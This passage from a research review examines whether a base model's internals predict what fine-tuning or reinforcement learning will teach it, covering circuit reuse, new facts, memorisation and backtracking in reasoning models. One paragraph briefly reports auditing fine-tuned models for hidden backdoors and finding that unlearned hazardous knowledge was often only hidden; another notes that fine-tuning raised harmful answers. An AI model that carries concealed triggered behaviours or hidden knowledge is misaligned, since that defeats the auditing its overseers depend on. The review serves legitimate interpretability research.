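Fine-tuning therefore changes behavior quickly in common contexts and not at all in contexts that never occur in the data. Real networks don't separate contexts so cleanly, but they show a similar pattern. *TuCo* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers translated prompts into languages that were probably rare in the fine-tuning data. This restored some of the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which fine-tuning had weakened, and made them more likely to produce harmful text.

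### Reuse in more recent models

Newer comparisons also find that models use the same components after fine-tuning, though often differently. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned separately on different language pairs. These models used the neurons in their middle and upper layers with almost identical relative frequencies. Cosine similarities were typically above 0.98, where 1 means the relative frequencies are identical. Each model resembled the other fine-tuned models more than it resembled their shared starting checkpoint, so fine-tuning had changed how much the models used each neuron, but in much the same way for every language pair.

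A shared circuit also doesn't guarantee shared behaviour. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model, on judging whether scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language, are malicious. Each of the 293 test pairs matched a malicious script with a harmless one containing the same suspicious commands. Intervening on a route from one head in the first layer to three heads in layer 12 cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 1.10, but changed the verdict in only 87 pairs. The route therefore carries much of the evidence but doesn't decide the verdict in most cases.

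Fetterman concludes that the security model inherited this route from Llama. The inheritance is indirect, since both models were trained separately from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The shared route most likely comes from that base model, but testing the base model itself would give stronger evidence. Security training tied the route more closely to particular command names, which improved ordinary classification but made the model miss some rewritten malicious scripts that Llama detected. In the failure that Fetterman localised best, the route still carried evidence that the script was malicious, but later computation reversed its effect. This resembles a wrapper, although here it caused an error.

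Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reveal changes that a comparison of raw activations misses. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Google's instruction-tuned model Gemma 3 1B IT on four separate tasks. After 2,000 examples of natural language inference, the activations in layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals. The similarity was only 0.557 when the same activations were passed through an SAE trained on the original model.

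These numbers conflict less than they appear to. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are about 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. The SAE also subtracts a constant before it computes features, and each feature activates only above a threshold, so a moderate shift can turn many features on or off. Some of the drop may also occur because the old dictionary fits the new activations poorly.

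Chopra found that in layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in how activations changed, depending on the task. In layer 22, the leading unusual direction accounted for at most 33%. The change was therefore fairly simple in the earlier layer and more spread out in the later one. Neither result shows whether fine-tuning created new features, because an SAE trained only on the original model has no entry for a feature that appeared later. Training a dictionary on both models at once can cause the opposite error, because the training objective can make a shared feature look unique to the fine-tuned model.

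Comparing individual neurons avoids the need for a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that a neuron's effect on the output is easier to interpret than the inputs it responds to. Those inputs can be unrelated, which is why researchers have often rejected neurons as units of analysis. A neuron in a feed-forward layer multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

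Their companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Some of the models had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also applied the method to models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and in most of these the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than removed.

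### What reuse proves

These comparisons show that fine-tuning often reuses what is already in the model. But they are retrospective, so they don't show that finding a circuit in a base model predicts that a behaviour will be easy to teach. A forecaster needs to know what fraction of the behaviours with a circuit in the base model turn out to be easy to teach. Suppose 20 of 100 behaviours are easy to teach and all 20 reuse an existing circuit, but so do 60 of the 80 hard ones. Finding a circuit would then raise the probability that a behaviour is easy to teach from 20% to only 25%.

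Changes that need a lot of training quite plausibly reuse existing components at a high rate too. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, often moves them only a little and can't add attention heads, so almost any fine-tuned model will share many components with its starting checkpoint. Even if a reasoning model reuses an existing direction to backtrack, meaning to abandon a line of thought and try another, that wouldn't by itself show how much training the behaviour needs.

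In the entity-tracking study, all three fine-tuned models started with the same 72-head circuit, but training on conversations raised accuracy by one percentage point and training on arithmetic raised it by 16. The starting circuit therefore can't explain this difference. Sampling alone had shown that Llama-7B could do the task before fine-tuning.

A circuit can be used to predict where a change will occur. *CRANE* (2026) tests this kind of prediction on neurons that matter for particular languages. The method selects neurons in the base version of Llama-2-7B and disables the same ones in the chat version, without searching again. Performance in the chosen language fell, most notably for Vietnamese, so some of the neurons kept their role through post-training. Disabling neurons selected only for being active had smaller and less consistent effects.

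Knowing where the relevant neurons are can also make training more efficient. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) located the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that specialise in one programming language, then updated only the modules containing them. The model wrote better code in that language than it did after standard LoRA, with fewer weights changed. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained similar savings from "keystone" neurons, a tiny set that forms mostly during pretraining and stays highly active across many tasks. Training only these neurons matched or beat training the whole model and did less damage to other abilities.

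These methods are closer to forecasting, because they measure the model before training and use the result to choose which weights to train. But they don't predict which behaviours will be easy to teach. Keystone neurons are especially uninformative about that, because the same set is used for every task. It would also help to compare each method with training the same number of randomly chosen weights, because changing fewer weights may itself protect other abilities.

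### When the feature is missing

If reuse were the only way to make a change cheap, the absence of a suitable feature would at least predict an expensive one. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that this doesn't always follow. In their setting, each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the correct output is a sum over m + 1 features:

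y = σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(wₘ₊₁·x)

Here σ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network learned the first m features perfectly during pretraining. It lacks the last feature and has a spare neuron in its place, with very small weights that point in a random direction.

The training procedure updates the output layer much faster than the hidden layer, so the output layer readjusts to make the best use of the hidden weights as soon as they move. Under this procedure, a hidden neuron changes direction at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its initial size. A spare neuron one hundredth the size of the others therefore changes direction up to 10,000 times as fast for the same gradient, and it can learn the missing feature before the old neurons have moved appreciably.

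The number of examples this requires grows in proportion to d and doesn't depend on m. When all the features are learned from scratch, the number grows at least in proportion to m times d. Pretraining thus reduces the data needed to learn the new feature, even though the pretrained model has no version of it, because the features it did learn already account for the rest of the answer. Pretraining reduces training time less, since Boursier and Flammarion's guarantee allows for an initial delay proportional to m, during which the spare neuron may turn very slowly.

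The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the features are orthogonal, that d is large compared with m², and that pretraining learned the old features exactly. Boursier and Flammarion dropped the orthogonality assumption in experiments with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, and the method still learned the new feature while barely disturbing the old ones.

In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning, which updates both layers at the same rate, fitted the training examples almost perfectly but distorted the old features and made larger errors on new data. Training only the output layer left the old features intact but couldn't add the missing one. All these runs began from the same kind of pretrained network, so their different results couldn't have been predicted from the network's contents alone. A forecast would also need to include the training procedure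 and, if the theory carries over to language models, how much of the new task the existing features leave unexplained.

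## New facts and new styles

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure to teach a model new facts and new ways of answering, but new facts are much harder to teach. A thousand examples can turn a base model into a competent assistant, whereas new facts take many passes through the training data, and learning them can damage the model's existing knowledge.

### Sorting questions before training

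Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by how well a model knew them before fine-tuning, then measured how fast it learned each kind. They used a pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions built from the public database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked the model each question using ten prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable token, and randomly sampled 16 more answers.

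| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Random answers (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Known | all correct | any result |
| Maybe Known | some correct | any result |
| Weakly Known | none correct | at least one correct |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct |

This is the sampling forecast from the start of the report, applied to one fact at a time, and it uses no activations. It can't prove that a fact is absent. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time, there is about an 80% chance that 160 samples will include it. At 0.1%, they usually won't include it, and the question will count as Unknown.

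Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown questions more slowly than the Known ones. When accuracy on separate development questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had usually learned both.

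Further runs used training questions from a single category. The table shows accuracy on test questions about other facts, at the early peak and after all 50 passes.

| Training questions | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe Known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly Known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Learning the Unknown facts reduced accuracy most on test questions that the model had originally answered correctly under every prompt. Accuracy on these questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end of training.

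A linear formula fitted to the mixed runs describes the damage:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K is the share of the training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned so far, and U is the same for Unknown examples. In a half-and-half mixture, a model that has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the Unknown ones, it should score about 36.4%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were missing from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The coefficient on U for these questions was only −3.0.

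The examples were sorted before training, so the order in which the model learned them counts as a successful forecast. Because the coefficients were estimated after training, from one model and one type of question, there is no reason to expect the same values for other models or questions.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trace the errors to the degradation of existing knowledge during training, rather than to the model learning to make things up. Their remedy is self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier outputs as training targets to limit how far it drifts. If they are right, how many errors a new fact causes depends partly on how much the training procedure disturbs existing knowledge, and questioning the starting model about the new fact would not reveal this.

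New information also takes less training to learn when it follows a rule. *TRAP* (2026), a study of private data in fine-tuning, trained models on records of applicants, each with a portal number. When the numbers followed an easy rule, the model learned it within a few passes through the data and could work out the numbers of applicants it had never seen. When the model couldn't find the pattern, it could only lower its loss by memorising which number went with each name. This kind of memorisation kept increasing until roughly ten times as many passes as it took to reach the best validation score.

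### Predicting what a model will memorise

Gekhman and colleagues sorted short facts with known answers. Ordinary fine-tuning data consists of longer passages, and a developer may want to know in advance which ones the model will later repeat word for word. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning*, an online demonstration from 2026, predicts this for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, using only measurements of the base model. It has a separate classifier for each of four public datasets of web pages, books, code and mathematics. The classifiers were trained on one fine-tuning run, and the demonstration compares their risk scores with what the model wrote after a second run.

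That is strictly a forecast, since the scores use nothing from the run they predict. But the demonstration doesn't give an overall accuracy, list its features or compare its scores with simpler predictors. The "base-model features" may also include quantities such as perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text), which is calculated from output probabilities, not activations.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) does report features and accuracy for a closely related experiment. It covers distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia on a million web passages and used it to teach Pythia-1.4B on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorised if the student, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the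 next 50 exactly. The student memorised 706 passages, or about 0.07%, compared with about 0.17% for the same small model after ordinary fine-tuning.

A simple classifier predicted which passages would be memorised, using only the teacher's perplexity on each passage and the passage's size after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program. It found every memorised passage in the test data, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorised. Adding measurements from a small model fine-tuned in the ordinary way didn't help.

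The classifier's task was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the test data contained three unmemorised passages for every memorised one. A precision of 99.4% at that ratio means that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the unmemorised passages. At the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 of the full million passages, alongside the 706 memorised ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged passages would be memorised. A developer could still delete them all without losing much data. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 memorised passages and repeated the distillation, the new student memorised only four others.

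None of this requires the base model's internals. Compressed size, which had by far the largest weight in the fuller version of the classifier, is almost entirely a property of the text. The teacher had already trained on the passages, so its perplexity partly reflects what a larger model had learned from them.

There is nevertheless good reason to think that the model matters. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned small models from the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 families on the same data and found no overlap between the passages the three memorised. Yet the passages' compressibility was correlated across the families at 0.95 or higher. Compression can therefore narrow a million passages to thousands of candidates, but it can't identify the ones that a particular model will memorise. Passages that one family memorised had high perplexity for the others, which suggests that measuring a model's output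 probabilities might be enough to identify which candidates it will memorise.

Forecasts from partial training runs have been disappointing. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that sequences memorised by a partly trained model were usually memorised by the finished model too, but that this method missed many sequences unless most of the training was already done. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training dynamics, still lists predicting which specific sequences a model will memorise as an open problem. For models fine-tuned as classifiers, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, could identify early in training which examples were vulnerable to memorisation, but this also requires starting the run.

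Exact repetition is also a poor sign that a model has learned something new. A model can complete a list of consecutive numbers because the list is predictable, which *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* calls reconstruction. The paper distinguishes this from recitation, where the text occurs many times in the training data, and recollection, where the text is neither common nor predictable. Recollection is the relevant case for a new fact. *Prior Aware Memorization* (2026) found that between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier work had labelled as memorised were statistically common. Borkar and colleagues' classifier favours compressible, low-perplexity text, so it may mostly find passages that the model could nearly produce already.

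### A thousand examples of style

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, writing that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

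Two of their smaller experiments give more evidence about how many examples are needed. In one, increasing the number of examples sixteenfold, with their quality held constant, did not further improve the judged quality of a smaller model's answers. In the other, adding only 30 multi-turn conversations raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Presumably so few were enough because the base model had already read many conversations in pretraining.

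Later in 2023, Lin and colleagues looked for the same effect in individual tokens. They had an aligned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same text up to each position and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at about 78% of positions and outside its top three at about 8%. The tokens that shifted were largely stylistic, such as openings, connecting phrases and warnings. They then built a prompt, URIAL, from instructions and three examples in the desired style, and found that it made base models behave much like aligned ones without further training.

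The token counts make the two models look more alike than they are, because at every position the base model is continuing text that the aligned model wrote. After a well-organised opening, the next step may be obvious to both. The few remaining differences can also decide whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one shifted token in a long answer decides whether the total of a shopping bill is correct. The amounts are $204, $160 and $330. The chat model correctly gives the total as $694, but the base model prefers an 8 as the first digit.

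Chen and colleagues compared several lightweight ways of imitating alignment on Llama 2. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
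| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Trained on the LIMA examples | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Output layer retrained | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Full chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

None of the lightweight methods matched the chat version. The thousand LIMA examples, which did so well with human judges, closed only a small part of the gap in mathematics. They didn't teach refusal either. On a set of harmful questions, training on them raised the share of harmful answers from 66% to 84% for the 7B model and from 80% to 82% for the 13B model. Retraining the output layer worked better, but unlike the other methods, it relied on full post-training, because Chen and colleagues trained the layer to imitate the chat version.

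### The objection from larger datasets

Raghavendra and colleagues made the main empirical case against the hypothesis in 2024. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples and graded them on objective benchmarks rather than human preference. Performance followed a power law in the number of examples, much as pretraining performance does with scale. In mathematics and in questions that require combining several facts, models learned the right style from a handful of examples, but their scores kept rising well after that. Suitable post-training also made models better at using new knowledge.

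Both findings can be true because they concern different targets. Human judges reward an answer's organisation and tone, which a model can get right after a few examples, but a well-organised wrong answer earns no credit on a mathematics benchmark. The results on facts also suggest that fine-tuning changes more than format. Gekhman and colleagues used the same question-and-answer format in all their training sets, yet training on Maybe Known questions produced a better model than training on Highly Known ones. They conclude that fine-tuning also affects how well a model uses knowledge it already has.

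Vergara-Browne and colleagues handle the objection by building the target score into the definition of superficiality, so a task can require a short program to reach one score and a much longer one to reach the next. A program no larger than a single image file brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, but much larger programs added almost nothing. Prompts give the best results for the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a small subset of the data for medium ones, and adapters for the longest.

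The definition makes the hypothesis testable but also weaker. The hypothesis is now that many useful tasks become easy once a pretrained model is available, and Raghavendra and colleagues' results don't contradict that.

### Absent, rarely shown or easily shown

Whether something is a fact or a style therefore only roughly predicts how hard it is to teach. It matters more whether the model lacks the information, has it but rarely expresses it, or has it and expresses it easily.

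If the base model lacks the information, the training data has to supply it, and the minimum size of the prompt or adapter grows with the amount missing. A thousand unrelated seven-digit numbers contain about 23,000 bits, and no shorter prompt or adapter can make a model that lacks them recite them all. A style can take far fewer bits because one short instruction can apply to every answer. Translation is like a style in this respect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a 3,992-bit program, far too short to contain a French dictionary, to raise Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

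Sampling identifies the answers a model gives easily, and a Weakly Known answer is one that is present but rarely given. If the correct answer never appears in the samples, we can't determine from sampling whether it is rare or missing, but activations can provide some evidence. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues trained a probe on the internal states of three open models to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than the models' own output probabilities did, with an average gap of 40%. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

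Such hidden facts may not be easy to bring out. To test this, one could use a probe before fine-tuning to separate the Unknown questions whose answers the model already encodes from the rest, then check whether the model learns those answers sooner and with less damage to its other knowledge.

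## Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. Partway through, they often backtrack by suggesting that something may be wrong, typically starting with "Wait" or "Hmm", and trying another approach. Base models seldom do this unprompted, so backtracking is a good test of whether a base model's activations can contain signs of a behaviour that rarely appears in its output.

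### A direction that only the trained model acts on

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) compares the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The company DeepSeek made the second model by distillation, fine-tuning the first on text written by R1, its much larger reasoning model.

Ward and colleagues had the distilled model answer 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran both models over this same text and recorded the activations in layer 10, between 13 and 8 tokens before each backtrack. That window usually falls at the start of the preceding sentence, before the word "Wait" has appeared. For each model, they computed

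v = (average activation before backtracking) − (average activation at sampled positions throughout the text)

This gave one steering vector from the base model and one from the distilled model. They added each vector to each model as it generated text, and measured the share of its words that were "wait" or "hmm". Both vectors increased backtracking in the distilled model by a similar amount, but neither made the base model backtrack.

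The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to zero, but we should expect some similarity between two models when one started from the other's weights and both are given the same text.

A model might write "Wait" after almost any disturbance, so Ward and colleagues tried five other interventions on the distilled model. They amplified its existing activations, and separately added its average activation, random noise, a vector computed from sentences that made deductions, and a vector computed from sentences that set up the problem. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of these, although random noise also produced a noticeable number of extra "Wait"s. The backtracking vector also does not work simply by raising the probability of particular words. When they projected the base model's layer-10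 vector onto the output vocabulary, it did not favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but were worse at causing backtracking.

What the direction represents is still unclear. It is present in much of the text and doesn't reliably mark where the model backtracks, so Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together. In a shorter account of the study, Ward, Lin and colleagues write that their tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive.

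Counting words is also a rough way to measure backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the passages flagged by keyword as backtracking when no steering was applied, but only 48% at the strongest steering setting checked, so some of the extra "Wait"s probably didn't begin a real change of approach. The researchers also read passages themselves and put the share of genuine cases higher, at about 83%.

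### Why the asymmetry matters

The base model already had this direction, but adding it affected backtracking only after reasoning training. Training must have changed how the rest of the model responds to it. The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B, by contrast, already tracked entities before fine-tuning. A forecaster who screened directions by adding them to the base model and watching its output would have discarded the backtracking direction.

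The asymmetry may not hold for every base model. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed a similar vector for Qwen2.5 from activations at the token just before "wait", then amplified the model's existing activations along that direction. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its answers became about twice as long. Neither change proves that the model backtracked more. But when the researchers gave the 1.5B base model a distilled model's reasoning up to the word "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% when it wrote its own reasoning. So at least one base model can backtrack when given suitable preceding text.

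*Thinking Leakage* (2026) also reports that steering "base" models changes their accuracy, answer length and how often they use reflective words. However, these models include Qwen3-8B, a hybrid reasoning model already trained to think at length. That earlier training may be why it responds to the steering vector.

Such directions may plausibly represent low confidence. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its working, they prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a confidence vector by subtracting the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. In Olmo 3, subtracting this vector raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking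 word by 0.36, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22. A vector fitted directly to the difference between backtracking and stopping had about the same total effect but changed the confidence ratings much less.

Most of the backtracking in these models was rechecking. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one answer, but repeated it so that it appeared about five to nine times. Cheng and colleagues extended the link between confidence and backtracking to larger models. However, they steered only trained models, so they didn't test whether the asymmetry that Ward and colleagues found also holds in those larger models.

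### Steering a base model with a trained model's decisions

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that a base model already has most of the mechanisms of reasoning, and that post-training teaches it when to use them. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a trained reasoning model determines when to steer it.

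They first needed a list of the kinds of steps that reasoning involves. They averaged a reasoning model's activations over each of 430,122 sentences in its answers to exam questions, then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. The autoencoder had only 5 to 50 directions, with at most three active in any sentence, so it had to sort sentences into broad groups. Another language model then named each group after reading examples from it. Between 10 and 20 groups described the reasoning fairly well, with names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".

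In the final, 2026 version of the study, Venhoff and colleagues then ran the base model over text written by the trained model. They found the positions where the base model's most likely next token differed from the actual one, and trained a steering vector for each group to make the base model predict the trained model's token. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength of the vector at each position. As the hybrid generates text, the trained model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid uses the trained model's activations to identify the kind of step and adds the matching vector to the base model.

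The table shows results on MATH500 for six of the nine pairs of models.

| Base model | How the trained model learned | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Trained accuracy | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 5.9% |
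| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrid closed an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 8% for the four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its existing mechanisms, while distillation also changes the mechanisms.

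The results for larger models support this conclusion less strongly. At 32B, the hybrid still closed 94% of the gap on the easier GSM8K problems. But on MATH500 the remaining gap grew with model size, from 0.4 percentage points at 0.5B to 14 at 32B. The larger models gained something from reinforcement learning that these vectors did not provide.

The numbers also changed considerably between versions. The first version reported that the hybrid closed 56% of the gap on GSM8K for the Llama pair, the pair that Ward and colleagues studied. In the final version, the hybrid scored slightly below the base model. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'*, tried to reproduce an early version on the smallest pair and found the hybrid 14.6 points below the base model, while the paper had reported a drop of 3.0 points. Nasvytis's simple answer-checking program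 missed some correct answers, but a more lenient checker widened the drop to 19.0 points.

The failure on the Llama pair fits what Ward and colleagues found. If distillation built the mechanism that acts on the backtracking direction, we wouldn't expect steering to produce backtracking in a base model without it. This would also explain how *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* could conclude that supervised fine-tuning reuses features the base model already has, because a model can reuse old features and still need new connections to act on them.

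### What the hybrid borrows

The trained model contributes a great deal to the hybrid. It helps determine where to steer and which kind of step to take. Its text supplies the training targets for the vectors and for the network that sets their strength. In the 1.5B model, the first layer of that network alone has about 790,000 weights. Training vectors to imitate a reasoning model is a small fine-tuning run, so the vectors could teach the base model something new.

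Venhoff and colleagues tested each part of the 1.5B and 32B hybrids trained with reinforcement learning by removing it. The full hybrids closed about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made both hybrids worse than their base models, so the strength network can't produce the gains without the right directions. Steering at random positions made the small hybrid worse than its base model but still closed 28% of the gap for the large one. These tests support the view that timing matters, but also confirm that the hybrid depends on decisions the base model didn't make.

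A simpler method does about as well without any steering vectors. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They replaced its preferred next token with that of its reinforcement-learning-trained version wherever the two differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. A hybrid can therefore close most of the gap without anyone identifying a reasoning mechanism inside the base model.

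Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a gain equal to 35% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting the first two tokens of an answer can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

Adding more backtracking words doesn't have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. This supports the idea that timing matters, but most of the useful changes in their main experiment didn't involve backtracking. In 38 correct answers to problems the base model had always failed, about 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". They propose, but did not run, a more direct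 test that would keep only the reflective words the trained model inserts and compare them with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

Other evidence suggests that "when, not how" is only partly right. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most probable answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, so the solutions were already available. But adding the internal change made by reinforcement learning directly to the base model recovered only a small fraction of the gain. In controlled experiments, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught models when to use strategies they had already learned, and also improved how they carried out those strategies on longer problems.

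### What a forecast would require

Ward et al. and Venhoff et al. looked for these directions because they already knew how reasoning models behave, and they found the directions using text the trained models wrote, so neither group made a forecast.

For distilled models, a researcher could compute the direction before training the student, because the teacher's text already exists. They could mark the backtracking in R1's text and run the base Llama model on it. But finding a direction would predict very little about what the student will learn. Average activations differ at least slightly between almost any two kinds of sentence, so the method will return a vector for nearly any behaviour, including those the student never learns.

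A real forecast would need a list of candidate directions, ranked before training by how likely training is to give each one a new effect on behaviour. After training, the researcher would add each direction to the activations of the base and trained models to check the predictions. Suppose the list has 50 directions and training gives ten of them a new effect. Ten directions chosen at random would include two of these on average, so the top ten in the ranking would have to include clearly more than two. The list must also contain directions that training leaves alone, or no prediction could fail. The deduction and problem set-up vectors that Ward and colleagues used as controls don't serve this purpose, because the researchers tested whether those vectors caused backtracking, not whether training had changed their effect on deduction or set-up.

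Cheng and colleagues computed the confidence vector from confidence ratings, not from examples of backtracking, which suggests one way to find candidate directions. *The Value Axis* (2026) offers another candidate, a direction that represents whether a model is on the right track. Researchers could look for both in a base model before training it to reason.

Ranking the candidates is harder. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores each layer of a model by how well steering should work there, and the scores correlated with actual success at 0.66 to 0.93 across 12 tests. But the score predicts the effect of steering the current model, not the effect of training it. The score was also zero in the first 70% to 80% of layers, whereas the backtracking direction worked best around layer 10 of 32, so this method would probably have ranked that direction near the bottom.

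Any such ranking should also beat predictions from the base model's output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's confidence in its next token indicates where reinforcement learning will change its predictions most. A forecast from activations could add to this by predicting which token the trained model will choose there, which the base model's confidence doesn't indicate.

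## Why the same reinforcement learning helps Qwen more than Llama

Backtracking is one of several habits that help a model make good use of a longer answer. Reinforcement learning can strengthen these habits if the base model already shows them now and then, but may achieve little if it never does. Researchers have given the same reinforcement learning to two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and got very different results. The families differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause. The best evidence comes from a study that changed the starting model and then repeated the training.

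### Four habits in a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires a lot of searching but little mathematical knowledge.

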